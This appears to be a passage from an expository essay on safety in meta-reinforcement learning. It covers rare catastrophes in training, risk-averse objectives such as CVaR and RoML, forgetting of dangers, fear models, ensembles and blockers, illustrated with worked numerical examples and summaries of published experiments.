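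$$Q = \text{mean} + \beta \times \text{variance}$$

In the ten-step example with $C = 5{,}000$, the blind gamble has a variance of about 25,175. With $\beta = -0.001$, its score falls from 14.98 to about −10.2, well below the 10 for playing safe. The score for inspecting barely changes. A very slight aversion to variance would therefore be enough to stop the gamble, but the standard objective does not penalise variance.

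An ambiguity-neutral agent acts as though it knew the probabilities, even when it doesn't. Suppose traps appear in one task in 100 in use, ten times as often as in training. The blind gamble then averages −30.2, while inspecting still averages 17.91. A recurrent agent can often correct a mistaken prior as evidence comes in, but here it gets no evidence against gambling until the catastrophe happens.

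Ortega and colleagues warned of this weakness in 2019. They wrote that strategies for minimising expected loss are insensitive to risk and brittle when the model of the world is wrong. They wanted agents trained in an imperfect simulator to explore the real world cautiously, and suggested changing the mix of training tasks to achieve this.

### Fixed habits and learned caution

An agent that always plays safe and an agent that inspects both avoid the trap, but only the inspecting agent learns anything about its task. Trial length partly determines which agent training produces. With $C$ still at 5,000 and a trial of two steps, inspecting earns 1.999 and playing safe earns 2, so the agent should play safe without inspecting. With three steps, inspecting is better, earning 3.998 compared with 3, because the agent has enough time left to use what it learns.

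Lange and Sprekeler, in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied this choice in a bandit problem with two arms. One arm always pays 0. The other has an average payment $\mu$ that stays fixed within a trial and varies between trials, following a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Individual payments also vary around $\mu$. The agent has $T$ pulls, and it can spend the first $n$ on the uncertain arm before settling on whichever arm looks better. The best $n$ is

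$$n^\star = \arg\max_n \; \left\{-n + \mathbb{E}\left[(T - n)\,\mu\,P(\hat\mu > 0)\right]\right\}$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the agent's estimate of $\mu$ after exploring. The first term is the expected cost of exploring, 1 per pull. The second is what the agent expects to earn afterwards, when it stays with the uncertain arm only if its estimate is positive.

The calculation is easiest when payments have no noise, because one pull then reveals $\mu$ exactly. With $\sigma_p = 1$, the chance of finding a good arm is worth about 0.083 for each remaining pull. In a trial of 100 pulls, exploring once earns $-1 + 99 \times 0.083$, or about 7.2, against 0 for never trying the arm. In a trial of 10 pulls, it loses 0.25. If the tasks are more alike, with $\sigma_p = 0.5$, exploring loses about 0.6 even with 100 pulls. The agent should ignore the uncertain arm in every such task, including the few where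 it is the better one.

Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² agents over a wide range of these settings and found the same division. Some agents explored and then chose. Others went straight to the arm that gives a reward of 0 in every task, and their memory settled into a single state instead of two. The boundary between the two kinds of behaviour was sharp. Near it, 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights split into a group that explored and a group that never tried the uncertain arm. Two agents trained on the same tasks can therefore treat an unknown option completely differently, so testing one may reveal little about the other.

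Lange and Sprekeler found the same effect of trial length in a grid world with three goals. The smallest reward was always in the same place, the middle one was in any of five places, and the largest was in any of eleven. After reaching any goal, the agent was returned to its starting corner. Agents trained on short trials repeatedly walked to the small, certain reward. Those trained on longer trials searched for the middle reward, and those trained on still longer trials searched for the largest. Agents did worse when tested on trials of a different length from those they were trained on. They point out that engineers may want a robot to adapt within a few steps, before it damages itself, but that training it on short trials favours fixed behaviour with too little exploration.

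A fixed habit is cautious only if the safe option is better on average, as it is in the researchers' bandit. In the ten-step example without inspection, training produces a habit of gambling. Longer trials favour gambling more, because an agent that survives its first risky action can collect the higher reward for the rest of the trial. With $C = 5{,}000$, playing safe earns 5 on average in a five-step trial and gambling earns 4.99, but gambling earns more in any trial of six steps or more.

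### When training misses a precaution that pays

The argument so far assumes that the outer loop finds the best policy, but on harder problems it may not. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) suggests that unnecessary detail in a recurrent agent's memory can make complex exploration harder to learn. The ten-step example shows a more basic obstacle.

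Early in training, an agent may inspect and then ignore the result. With $C = 5{,}000$, inspecting and then gambling regardless earns 12.98, while gambling straight away earns 14.98. Inspecting earns more than gambling straight away only once the agent heeds the warning in about 40 percent of the tasks that have a trap. Until then, training discourages inspection, and an agent that doesn't inspect can't learn to heed the result.

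*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) identified this problem in existing meta-RL methods. It arises when exploring means giving up immediate reward and leads to more reward later only if the agent reliably uses what it finds. One of the paper's tests is a bandit problem with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other arms average 0 across tasks, but in any one task some of them usually give much more than 0.5. In four out of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the first arm, for a total reward of exactly 50. When Norman and Clune lowered the first arm's reward to 0, RL² learned to explore and its total reward more than doubled, even though no arm gave more than before.

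Another test uses dark rooms of nine by nine squares, each with eight hidden objects. The agent has ten episodes of nine steps. The objects give rewards anywhere from −4 to 2, so two thirds of them are traps, and stepping on an unknown object gives −1 on average. The other third are treasures that give 1 on average, so trying an object is worthwhile only if the agent would go back to a treasure more than three times. The hardest test is a maze that the agent sees through simulated distance sensors. It can see where the goals are, but each has only a 30 percent chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives −1.

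The table gives the average total reward per trial. VariBAD is the explicit-belief method from the previous section. HyperX adds a bonus to VariBAD for visiting unfamiliar states, and the bonus fades during training. First-Explore is Norman and Clune's own method.

| Test | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX | First-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, first arm pays 0.5 | 56.1 | – | – | 127.7 |
| Bandit, first arm pays 0 | 117.9 | – | – | 128.4 |
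| Dark rooms with traps | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| Dark rooms without traps | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| Maze | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

In the rooms with traps, RL² and VariBAD agents learned to stand almost still. In the maze they turned on the spot and never reached a goal, although the best possible policy earns up to 0.64. Longer training did not help. Staying in place kept the agents out of traps and might look like caution, but they had learned only that moving lowered their score. They had not learned to tell a trap from a treasure or to remember which was which.

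First-Explore avoids the problem by training two policies. The exploit policy is trained to maximise reward in a single episode, given the record of earlier exploration. The explore policy is rewarded only for how much its episodes improve the exploit policy's results. After training, Norman and Clune test which number of exploration episodes gives the highest total reward, and the agent explores for that many before switching to the exploit policy. In the bandit problem, it explored for about ten pulls and then earned close to the maximum reward.

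The drawback is that the explore policy isn't trained to avoid negative rewards. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that tries a new recipe and makes mistakes that endanger people, even though the reward penalises such mistakes. They suggest adding a safety penalty to the explore policy, but did not test this.

Related methods for language models carry the same risk. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) recommends a variant of RL² that rewards only the last episode of a trial, because the usual objective can collapse into greedy behaviour. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) lets search agents use exploration episodes that earn zero reward in training, and reports that this helped on a task requiring several rounds of searching. Both methods use the free exploration described in the first section, which probably does little harm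 when an agent is only looking things up but would be riskier for a robot.

### Does safety depend on what the agent is aiming at?

In a debate on an online forum, one alignment researcher argued that learned exploration raises a different kind of safety problem from random exploration. Older RL methods explore by adding random noise to a policy. Under the "ε-greedy" rule, for example, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε. If the policy is safe without the noise, engineers only need to check that occasional random actions do little harm on average in that environment. When the agent has learned to explore, they can't check the policy and its exploration separately, because a single policy both gathers information and uses it.

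Such an agent also looks only for information that serves the goal it has learned. Suppose its designers want it to reach the end of a maze, but it has learned to look for a green arrow that marked the end in training. In a larger maze it may search skilfully for the arrow, but it has no reason to find out whether its designers meant the arrow or the end of the maze. Better exploration would then make the agent more capable without bringing its goal closer to the one its designers intended.

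A critic replied that this mixed up two kinds of exploration. Across episodes, a human-written rule such as ε-greedy determines how the agent collects training data, and the agent does not weigh the value of information. Within an episode, the policy itself may explore to work out which environment it is in. Deep RL optimises reward within an episode, so it gives the policy no incentive to give up reward now to benefit a later episode. The critic added that ε-greedy exploration isn't safe in the usual sense, since a random step can land the agent in a trap.

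The proponent accepted the distinction but said it becomes less clear when a system keeps learning after deployment. Another participant expected episode boundaries to become obsolete, since people learn without them. The critic answered that we would still have to ask whether the training process rewards the exploration.

Meta-RL trains an agent on trials of several episodes, so what the agent learns in one episode can help it in later ones. Treat the ten steps of the earlier example as ten one-step episodes on the same task, with $C = 5{,}000$. An agent trained on single episodes earns 1 by playing safe, 0 by inspecting and about −3 by gambling, so it plays safe. An agent trained on the whole trial learns to inspect first. If it can't inspect, it gambles, because it can earn more in the other nine episodes if it survives the first. Training on trials therefore teaches an agent to inspect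 before it acts, but it can also teach the agent to take a risk in the first episode that wouldn't be worth taking if there were only one.

The critic's reply therefore works for ordinary RL but not for exploration across episodes within a trial. As the proponent feared, engineers can't switch that exploration off and keep the rest of the policy. If the reward leaves out a harm, such as the electrified floor tile from the first section, the agent will explore as though the harm did not exist, even if it has no elaborate goal of its own. The reply still applies between trials, because the agent loses its memory when a trial ends, so training does not reward it for exploring to benefit the next one.

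However, an agent can explore even without an incentive to do so. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a transformer on tasks that repeated for a random number of episodes, 30 on average in the main version. One task was Frozen Lake, a grid with a goal and several holes. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, the agent scored 0.67. Its score fell to about zero when the grid changed after every episode, or when its memory was too short to be useful. But when they removed all credit for later episodes from the training objective, the agent still scored 0.41, and in a bandit problem it did about as well as before. They think the network's choices vary almost randomly when it has little evidence and vary less as it gets more, much as in posterior sampling.

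In the main version, the agents spent about 9 percent of their time steps in holes early in a series of episodes and 2 percent by the middle. They learned this caution afresh in each task, which was possible only because a fall lost them at most the reward for one episode.

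## What happens when catastrophes are rare in training, and does practising the worst tasks help?

In the ten-step example with a penalty of 5,000, inspecting first is the best policy even if only one task in 1,000 has a trap. Training may still fail to produce this policy, because the agent may never meet a trap, or may meet so few that their effect on its weights is lost in noise. Even an agent that has learned to avoid traps can forget to do so as training goes on.

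### Too few tasks

Suppose engineers draw a fixed set of tasks and train an agent only on those. If one task in 1,000 has a trap, the set may contain none, in which case an agent that does as well as possible on the set will gamble.

One trap in the training set is not always enough for the agent to learn to inspect, because it learns how common traps are from that set. Inspecting is worthwhile only if at least one task in about 2,500 has a trap, so in a set of 3,000 tasks the agent has to encounter at least two traps. The table gives the odds of encountering enough traps.

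| Training tasks | Chance of no trap | Traps needed to make inspecting pay | Chance that gambling looks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 2 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 2 | 4% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 4 | 1% |

Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, began the formal study of how many training tasks an agent needs. They measure its *regret*, the amount by which its average result on new tasks falls short of the Bayes-optimal policy's. If the agent learns the policy that does best on $N$ randomly drawn tasks, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

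$$\text{regret} \le C_{\max}\,T\,\sqrt{\frac{2 \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss in one step, $T$ is the number of steps in a trial, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of possible policies. The agent can respond differently to every history, so $\log|\Pi|$ grows exponentially with $T$, and so does the number of tasks the bound requires.

In general, no proof can remove this growth. Tamar and colleagues construct a problem with $2^T$ tasks in which even $2^T$ training tasks are too few. Each task has its own binary code, which the agent can usually read from the states it visits, and the right final action depends on the code. An agent that meets a code it didn't see in training doesn't know which action to take. If all codes are equally common, $2^T$ random draws miss about 37 percent of them.

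The proposed remedy is regularisation, here a penalty that discourages extreme action probabilities. It makes training *stable*, meaning that leaving out any single task changes the trained agent's losses only slightly. Stability helps average performance, but it can be a drawback when catastrophes are rare. If only one training task has a trap, stable training must produce nearly the same policy with that task as without it.

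Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, took a different approach. They first estimate the task distribution from the training set and then train the agent on the estimate. When there are only $m$ possible tasks, the regret after $n$ training tasks is, with high probability, at most

$$2\,C_{\max}\,T\,\sqrt{\frac{2\,(m + 1 + \ldots)}{n}}$$

where the dots stand for a term that grows like $\log n$. The earlier bound for this case had the probability of the rarest task in a denominator, so it became useless as that task became rarer. The new bound avoids this, but it still depends on the largest loss. In the trap example there are two kinds of task. Even if we take $C_{\max}T$ to be only 5,000, the bound guarantees a regret below 1 only after more than 600 million tasks, although the table shows that 10,000 are nearly always enough. The bound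 is so loose because it has to cover every problem of that size, including the most awkward ones.

Rimon and colleagues also tested the idea with VariBAD. The agent had to find a goal hidden on a half-circle after training on a fixed set of 10 to 40 goals. They added "dream" tasks, made by slightly varying the agent's internal descriptions of the real ones. On 50 new goals, the dream tasks raised the average return of agents trained on 20 or 30 tasks. With 40 tasks, ordinary VariBAD was already close to optimal, and with 10, both versions failed. The test had no hazards, and because each dream task resembles some training task, a training set without hazards is unlikely to produce dream tasks that contain them.

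### Noise in the gradient

Most meta-RL experiments avoid the fixed set by drawing new tasks from a simulator throughout training. Over a million tasks, the agent in the example would meet about 1,000 traps. But the outer loop adjusts the weights after each batch, and nine out of ten batches of 100 tasks contain no trap. Gambling earns 2 points more per trial than inspecting in those batches, while inspecting earns 48 points more per trial in a batch with one trap. Inspecting is better by about 3 points on average, but the algorithm has to combine many batches correctly to learn this.

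Many algorithms make this harder because they limit the effect of unusually large rewards to keep training steady. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem with an agent for the video game Space Invaders. Its algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so they couldn't make the penalty for a catastrophe larger than the rewards the agent could collect in the rest of the game. In the ten-step example, clipping would reduce a penalty of 5,000 to 1, and no precaution to avoid it would be worthwhile.

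Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the same difficulty affects every part of a self-driving car that relies on deep learning. They compare two ways of estimating the gradient, the direction in which training should move the weights. One uses all the data. The other counts only the safety-critical events and treats the contribution of everything else as zero. If ordinary driving contributes nothing on average, both estimates are correct on average, but the first is noisier:

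$$\text{Var}(\text{all data}) \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\,\text{Var}(\text{critical events only})$$

where $\rho$ is the probability of a critical event. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. In terms of the probability itself, the variance grows as $1/\rho$.

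The formula also assumes that gradients are about as large in critical events as in ordinary ones. Liu and Feng think this is roughly true early in training, when the network's weights are still close to random, and say that their general conclusion doesn't strictly depend on it. The assumption fits the trap example poorly, because a fall has a far larger effect than anything else. Most of the noise there comes from variation in the number of traps per batch. For a batch of $N$ tasks with trap probability $p$, the ratio of signal to noise in the traps' contribution is about $\sqrt{Np}$. With 100 tasks and one trap per 1,000, it is about 0.3. Ignoring the safe tasks would not improve this ratio, but drawing traps more often, so that one task in ten had one, would raise it to about 3 with the same batch size.

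It is also hard to decide which events count as critical. The preprint of *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) warns that crash records alone may not work, because training also needs near-misses. Comparing the two shows which actions made the difference. Even a crash recording contains ordinary driving that teaches nothing about safety. The preprint also estimates that a car as safe as a human driver would have one fatal accident in about 100 million miles, so waiting for examples on the road is impractical.

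### Forgetting a danger that the agent avoids

Liu and Feng point out that the problem gets worse as a system improves, because a safer car has fewer critical events to learn from. In ordinary deep RL, this scarcity can undo what the agent has learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first released in 2016) studied agents that learn from a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. A new agent has many accidents and learns to avoid them. Newer, accident-free experience then fills the buffer. Nothing in the data now keeps the network's estimates for dangerous states low, so they drift as it learns about other states. Eventually the agent has another accident and the cycle repeats.

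Keeping every experience and sampling evenly from all of it only delays the problem, because accidents become a tiny share of the total. A neural network forgets in this way because it uses the same weights for every state, so learning about one state can change its estimates for another, unlike an agent that stores a separate value for each state.

Saunders and colleagues tested this explanation with the game Pong. They defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen. A penalty larger than everything the agent could win made catastrophes uncommon but did not eliminate them. In a second version, a program trained on human decisions blocked each catastrophic move, and the researchers counted how often the agent still attempted one after it had mastered the game. The table shows attempts per episode.

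| | Agent picks moves at random from its probabilities | Agent always picks its most probable move |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| Training stopped (learning rate of zero) | 0.003 | 0 |

When the randomness was removed from the agent's choices but training continued, the agent attempted more catastrophic moves. Attempts fell only when learning stopped, which suggests that the main cause was forgetting rather than random choice. During continued training, the agent's probability of making a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

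A recurrent meta-RL agent keeps its weights fixed in use, so it cannot forget in this way after deployment. But engineers have to stop training eventually, and if the probability of a disastrous move is still swinging this widely, the agent's safety depends on when they stop. The ten-step example shows why it might swing. Inspecting loses 2 points per trial, and that loss appears in every batch. The benefit appears only when the agent sometimes fails to inspect. An agent that inspects every time and heeds every warning never falls, so the closer training brings it to this behaviour, the less often its experience includes the penalty for falling.

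Lipton and colleagues propose keeping a permanent record of dangerous states. After each catastrophe, the agent stores the last few states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer. A second network, the fear model $F$, learns to tell them apart from equal numbers of each, however rare the dangerous ones are. The agent then subtracts a penalty from its estimate of how good an action is:

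$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $Q$ estimates future reward, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear penalty. If the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most $\varepsilon$, an accurate fear model lowers the best achievable average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. In two simple test problems, the agents learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely. In the Atari game Asteroids, they scored higher and lost fewer lives. The fear model has to recognise danger several steps ahead, while the catastrophe can still be avoided, and it needs real catastrophes to learn from.

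Collecting those examples can be expensive. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour needed to train their blocking program as

$$\text{time per observation} \times \text{observations per catastrophe} \times \text{catastrophes needed}$$

In Pong, the labour came to a little over four hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempts). This was manageable because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. If the agent had already learned to avoid them, and attempted one only about every 100,000 observations, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The paper suggests using agents that seek out catastrophes early on, or training an agent in simulation to seek them out.

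### Training on the worst fraction of tasks

The same idea can be applied to whole tasks. Training can concentrate on those where the agent does worst, so that traps become common in its experience. The usual measure for this is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average result over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \le q_\alpha(R)\right]$$

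where $q_\alpha(R)$ is the return that marks off the worst fraction. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches the single worst case. (Some papers number the levels the other way round and write $\text{CVaR}_{0.95}$ for the worst 5 percent.)

In the trap example, the worst 1 percent of 1,000 tasks is ten tasks. For an agent that gambles, these are the one task with the trap and nine without it, so its CVaR is $(-5{,}000 + 9 \times 20)/10 = -482$.

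| Tasks averaged over | Always risky | Always safe | Inspect first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.98 | 10 | 17.99 |
| Worst 10% | −30.2 | 10 | 17.91 |
| Worst 1% | −482 | 10 | 17.1 |
| Worst 0.1% | −5,000 | 10 | 9 |

One trap in every ten tasks is 100 times the original rate. In general, $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$ equals the average return after making the worst tasks up to $1/\alpha$ times as common. A recurrent agent learns its prior from its training tasks, so an agent trained on this new mixture starts each task with a prior that overestimates the danger.

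Focusing on the worst tasks can change which policy is best. With a smaller penalty of $C = 1{,}000$, gambling has a higher ordinary average than inspecting (18.98 versus 17.99), but a much lower average over the worst 1 percent of tasks (−82 versus 17.1). But the right $\alpha$ depends on how rare the traps are. If one task in a million has a trap, the worst 1 percent contains only one trap per 10,000 tasks, and with $C = 5{,}000$ an agent trained on that mixture still gambles. Inspecting becomes worthwhile only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.25 percent.

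The last row of the table shows the opposite mistake. If training considers only the worst task, inspecting earns 9 and always playing safe earns 10, so the agent learns never to inspect and gives up the higher reward in the other 999 tasks. In *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023) warn that worst-case training can make behaviour very conservative to guard against an extremely unlikely case. They propose CVaR as a compromise. For each batch, their method tries every task, estimates the threshold for the worst fraction, and trains only on the tasks beyond it.

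### RoML

Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, brought this objective to meta-RL. Their training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}[R \mid M]\right)$$

with the CVaR taken over tasks $M$. The expectation inside the brackets averages the agent's returns on one task, so the objective catches dangerous tasks but not rare accidents within a task. If a robot had the same small chance of falling in every room, all rooms would have the same average and there would be no worst rooms to practise on.

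Like the method of Wang, Lv and colleagues, their first algorithm, CVaR-ML, runs a batch of tasks and learns only from those with the lowest returns. Most modern algorithms reduce noise by subtracting a prediction of the return, called a baseline, from the actual return. In ordinary RL, a standard baseline is known to bias the gradient when training keeps only the worst episodes, and can even make the gradient point the wrong way.

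Greenberg and colleagues prove that this flaw disappears when the selection is over tasks. Let $P_M(x)$ be the probability density of return $x$ on task $M$, which depends on the weights $\theta$. The baseline $b$ enters the gradient through the term

$$b \int \nabla_\theta P_M(x)\,dx$$

The probabilities of all returns sum to 1, so their changes sum to 0 and the baseline term vanishes. If training uses only the worst episodes, the sum covers only some of the returns and the term no longer vanishes. If training uses every episode from the worst *tasks*, the sum is complete for each task. A robot's policy, for example, affects how often it falls into a pit, but not how often it is placed in a room with pits. The proof assumes that the agent's true average return on each task is known. But in the experiments, CVaR-ML estimated each task's difficulty from a single trial, so bad luck could make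 an easy task look hard.

CVaR-ML also wastes data. To learn from the worst 5 percent of tasks, it discards 95 percent of its experience. RoML, short for Robust Meta RL, changes which tasks it draws instead:

```
start with the original task distribution
repeat:
    draw a batch of tasks from the current distribution
    run the agent on them and train on all the results
    pick out the tasks with the lowest returns
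    refit the current distribution to those tasks
```

The refitting step is a standard technique called the cross-entropy method. By default RoML picks the 20 percent of the batch with the lowest returns. As the batches get harder, more than 20 percent may fall below the return that marks the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the *original* distribution. RoML then picks all of those, so it doesn't keep moving towards more extreme tasks. It also weights each task by its original probability divided by its current one, to correct for the change in how often it is drawn. RoML can run on top of almost any meta-RL algorithm, since it changes only the choice of tasks.

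In one test, Khazad Dum, the agent can take a short route across an abyss by bridge, but rain makes the bridge slippery, and the amount of rain varies from task to task. The agent isn't told the weather but can infer it. Ordinary VariBAD learned to take the bridge and occasionally fell. With $\alpha = 0.01$, both CVaR-ML and RoML learned to take a longer, safer route. RoML learned faster, and its average return was competitive with VariBAD's. This test is close to the problem of rare catastrophes, but the CVaR-ML and RoML agents seem to have learned to take the long route by habit rather than to check the weather first.

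The other tests used simulated walking and running robots whose weight, target speed or other properties varied. The table shows the average return over the worst 5 percent of 1,000 test tasks, for five of the twelve environments.

| Robot | What varies | VariBAD | VariBAD with RoML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Body mass | 1,072 | 1,259 |
| Cheetah | Target speed | −202 | −184 |
| Humanoid | Body mass | 1,283 | 1,378 |
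| Ant | Target location | −500 | −454 |
| Ant | Mass, head size and damping | 1,365 | 1,368 |

RoML improved this figure in all 18 comparisons, twelve with VariBAD and six with another meta-RL method, PEARL. It also slightly raised the ordinary average in five of them, perhaps because hard tasks are good practice. Some of the gains were negligible, such as the one in the last row, which is smaller than the variation between training runs. CVaR-ML failed on the cheetah, possibly because it learned from so few tasks at a time. It scored 38, compared with 1,072 for ordinary VariBAD.

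These results show that practising hard tasks makes agents better at them. They are weaker evidence about catastrophes, because the running robots' worst tasks were mostly ones where the robot was heavy or awkward to control, and a low score meant poor running rather than disaster.

### Predicting which tasks are hard

Later work has tried to find the worst tasks more accurately and efficiently. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes training as a game in which one player picks the hardest subset of tasks and the other adjusts the agent to reduce its losses on them. It shows that this process converges under certain conditions. It also replaces the crude estimate of the threshold with a more accurate one. With a batch of 20 tasks and $\alpha = 0.05$, the crude estimate would rest on a single task.

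Most of the computation goes into running the agent on tasks just to find out whether they are hard. To train on 16 tasks from the worst 5 percent, the standard method has to run 320 and discard 304. In *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) instead train a small network to predict the agent's loss from a description of the task, such as a robot's mass and target speed. The network learns from the losses recorded so far and scores a large pool of candidate tasks. The agent then runs only on those that seem hardest or whose difficulty is most uncertain. Wang, Xiao and colleagues report better results on the hardest tasks than earlier robust methods, with less computation.

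Such predictions go out of date because every update to the agent changes which tasks are hard for it. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, call this rank-flipping. For example, a heavy robot may be harder to control than a fast one before an update and easier afterwards. Older predictors estimate difficulty for the agent one step earlier, which adds an error of up to $L\eta G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ is the largest gradient, and $L$ measures how quickly losses change with the weights. Their predictor, a transformer, uses the latest batch of results to predict the losses after the next update. If it captures the trend, the error from this delay scales with $\eta^2$ instead of $\eta$. Wen and colleagues report more reliable difficulty estimates and better performance in meta-RL and language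 model training.

For language models, though, these samplers usually select prompts of medium difficulty, which the model answers correctly about half the time, because training on those improves it most. This is a sensible way to improve reasoning, but it would skip a prompt on which the model fails disastrously once in 1,000 attempts.

Predicting difficulty also requires that tasks with similar descriptions have similar risks. This is reasonable for rain or body mass, but it fails if one room in 1,000 has a trap and nothing in the room's description is connected with it. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in RoML. If its adjustable distribution has a single peak, it can concentrate on only one cluster of dangerous tasks at a time, and it may do badly when tasks have no natural order. For dangers they already know about, engineers can instead sort tasks into groups,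 such as all rooms with pits, and give more weight to the groups where the agent does badly. *Fast and Robust* (2025) lists this approach alongside CVaR.

### What oversampling can't fix

Oversampling reduces the noise in the gradient because more batches contain dangerous tasks. It helps less with forgetting. Once an agent handles a dangerous task as well as the others, that task is no longer among the worst, and the sampler may stop drawing it. RoML can reserve part of each batch for the original distribution to limit this, but that part was zero in most of its experiments. Even if trap tasks keep coming, an agent that heeds every warning gets no reminders of how bad a fall is. The permanent danger buffer of Lipton and colleagues addresses this problem.

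Oversampling also needs a simulator, or some other way for engineers to choose the training tasks, and the simulator must be able to produce the danger. CVaR can make a task at most $1/\alpha$ times as common, so a task with probability zero stays at zero however small $\alpha$ is. The predictive samplers likewise choose from candidates already drawn from the given task distribution.

RoML can go somewhat further because it changes the distribution's parameters. In Khazad Dum, rainfall follows an exponential distribution, so a storm at least ten times as heavy as average occurs in only about one task in 22,000. If RoML raised the average fivefold, storms that heavy would occur in about 14 percent of tasks. But changing the rainfall could not produce an icy bridge unless the simulator already included ice.

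## Can an agent avoid a danger it never met in training?

If an agent trained on wet bridges has to cross an icy one, its safety depends on how closely ice resembles anything it met in training. The problem is easier when the danger is familiar and only its position is new.

### Familiar dangers in new places

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested the easier version in five-by-five grid rooms, each with one lava square and one goal. The agent had 50 steps to reach the goal, earning 1 if it did and −1 if it stepped on the lava. It trained on a fixed set of rooms and then got a single episode in each new room. They treated running out of time as an acceptable failure and touching the lava as a catastrophe. They call this zero-shot meta-RL, because the agent trains on many tasks but cannot use rewards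 from a new task to adapt to it. A recurrent agent is in much the same position at the start of a trial, when its memory is still empty.

The basic agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even after training on 1,000 rooms, it walked into lava in new ones. Catastrophes were about as common when the agent could see the whole room as when it could see only the squares around it, so limited visibility was not the main reason.

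Kenton and colleagues tried two main remedies. One was an ensemble of nine networks, each trained from different random starting weights, and the agent averaged their value estimates. The other was a blocker, a network trained on records of which moves had ended in lava. If the blocker rated the agent's preferred move too dangerous, the agent tried its next choice, and the episode ended if no move passed. Both remedies reduced catastrophes substantially, even with few training rooms. But with more than 100 training rooms, the agent with the blocker reached the goal less often than the basic agent, possibly because the blocker rejected too many harmless moves.

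An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes. If each of nine networks chose the lava in 10 percent of new rooms, independently of the others, a majority of them would choose it in fewer than one room in 1,000. But networks that train on the same rooms are likely to share some mistakes, and averaging doesn't correct those.

The remedies did less well in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to jump over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on between 10 and 200 levels. Combining the agents' choices did not significantly reduce falls into lava on new levels. The researchers suspect this is because the fatal decision comes several steps before the fall, and the agent cannot avoid the lava once it has jumped. The rewards may also have contributed, because the agent lost 5 points whether it ran out of time or fell into lava, and so had little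 reason to prefer the harmless failure.

The ensemble could still be useful as an alarm that calls a human. Kenton and colleagues scored each moment of play with

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the five agents' value estimates, $\sigma$ is their spread, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights. For agents trained on 10 levels, including the spread gave better predictions of a fall one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, and less for agents trained on more levels. In this game, a warning one step ahead comes too late, because the agent is already in the air. A useful warning would have to come before the jump, when falls are harder to predict.

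A later CoinRun test gave ensembles less support. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a 2026 experiment by Czempin and colleagues in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent collected it there about 95 percent of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. The researchers let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of the level and compared ways of deciding when it should. Using an ensemble to decide was no better than asking for help on randomly chosen levels.

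Two simpler rules did better. In one, the agent asked for help when it gave a low probability even to its preferred action. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to get help the longer a level took. Plaut points out that the second rule works only because running to the wall does no harm. This experiment measured missed coins rather than deaths, so it doesn't contradict the earlier results on lava. But it does show that relying on disagreement can fail, because networks that have all learned to run to the right will agree with each other.

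### Two worlds that look the same

Better generalisation cannot always enable an agent to avoid a danger it never met in training. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear worktop and now finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the robot's training is consistent with all three.

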